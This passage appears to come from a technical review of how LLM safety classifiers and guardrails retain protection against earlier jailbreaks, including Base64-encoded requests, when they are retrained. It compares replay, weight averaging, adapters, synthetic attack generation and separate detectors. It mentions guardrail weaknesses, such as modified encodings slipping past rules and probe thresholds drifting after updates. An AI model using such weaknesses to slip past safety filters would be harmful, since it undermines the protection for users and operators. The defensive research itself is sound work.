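| Equal penalty on all weight changes | No | 14.4 | 18.5 | 3.81 |
| Better training settings | No | 4.6 | 8.1 | 4.89 |
| Random replay | Yes | 4.8 | 9.8 | 4.30 |
| A-GEM | Yes | 0.6 | 2.3 | 3.81 |
| Weight averaging | No | 2.7 | 3.1 | 4.33 |

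Adjusting the learning rate, the batch size and the number of batches per weight update prevented as much harm as random replay did. Smaller learning rates and larger batches generally helped. Operators should therefore tune these settings before judging how much replay contributes.

Weight averaging did better still. After each training step, it updates a running average of the weights:

θ_avg ← η θ_avg + (1 − η) θ.

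Kim and colleagues say this keeps the model close to its original weights. But with η = 0.25, the value used for the Dolly result, the original weights' direct share of the average falls below 0.1% after five steps. The formula as printed therefore does not explain why the method worked so well.

The benefit was also much smaller for disguised requests. After training on Dolly, the model answered 57.5% of jailbreak prompts with ordinary fine-tuning and 37.3% with weight averaging. For Qwen2.5, another language model, the figures were 83.1% and 70.6%. Kim and colleagues do not report the rates before fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much of this compliance was due to forgetting. Still, a low rate on plain requests does not guarantee a low rate on disguised ones.

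Low-rank adapters, which Yang and colleagues used for AdaptiveGuard, limit updates by leaving each original weight matrix fixed and adding the product of two thin trainable matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 adapter reduces the number of trained weights from 16.8 million to 65,536. Removing the adapter restores the old model exactly, but while it is attached, it can change the model's response to any input.

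Adapters reduced harmful answers from 16.0% to 3.7% in the Dolly experiment. But Alssum and colleagues used adapters in every run, including the plain fine-tuning that raised the rate to 66%. Their model had learned to refuse from only 10,000 examples, while Kim and colleagues started with a released chat model, and training settings may also have contributed to the difference. Testing on old attacks is therefore still necessary when adapters are used. Adapters may also learn new attacks less fully, since Ming and colleagues found that AdaptiveGuard's adapter updates were sometimes faster than Sangfor's retraining but reached a lower F1 on all six threats.

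Cho and colleagues combined weight averaging with replay, which neither of the two studies of refusals did. They had found that a network with a large store of old data learned new classes less well, so their method moves the 80% of weights that seem least active halfway back to their values before the update, then averages the weights over the rest of training. With 40% of old images stored, this raised accuracy from 71.6% for replay alone to 74.5%. In a separate comparison, averaging alone reached 72.3%, the partial reset alone 70.8%, and the two together 73.6%.

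The combination also worked on a language model that learned eight tasks in turn, scoring 2% to 9% higher than methods that keep a separate model for each task and merge them at the end. No published study appears to have tested DER, or replay with weight averaging, on a language-model safety classifier.

### Generated examples and separate detectors

An operator who has no stored examples of an attack can sometimes make new ones. For a new form of jailbreak, Sangfor's pipeline derives rewriting rules from the first confirmed examples and applies them to plain requests from a pool of more than 50,000 harmful and 50,000 harmless ones. Each rewritten request keeps its original label. The final guardrail reached F1 scores of 94.0, 97.1 and 92.4 on three sets of jailbreaks that the researchers reproduced from other groups' attack methods and kept out of training.

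The approach depends on how good the generated examples are. Sangfor's pipeline failed twice on attacks in a language with little training data because the language models wrote that language poorly, and the security team had to take over. Malware is harder to imitate, and the generated examples that Park and colleagues used recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to forgetting. Base64 examples are much easier to generate, since a short program can encode any number of current harmful and harmless requests without using old customer data.

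A separate rule or detector can also cover a rare attack. For example, a program could decode Base64 text and pass the result to the guardrail. Updating the guardrail would not affect the decoder, although the guardrail must still recognise the decoded request. Ming and colleagues object that rules miss new forms of attack and that systems which look up past attacks handle variants poorly. These objections matter less when the aim is to keep catching a known attack, but the rule would still miss a modified encoding.

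A detector that relies on another model's internal features is only partly separate from that model. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examines small classifiers of this kind that stay fixed while the language model changes. Fine-tuning the model with adapters pushed the detectors' false-alarm rates away from their targets. With the same amount of training, safety data did more damage than general instructions, possibly because it moved harmless prompts towards the side the detector labels harmful. The damage was greatest after only 25 steps, so a detector needs a new test, and probably a new threshold, after even a brief update.

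False alarms also add up across detectors. Forty detectors that each wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless prompts will together flag 3.9% of them if their errors are independent. Separate detectors are therefore more practical for a few dangerous, easily recognised attacks than for every category in the buffer.
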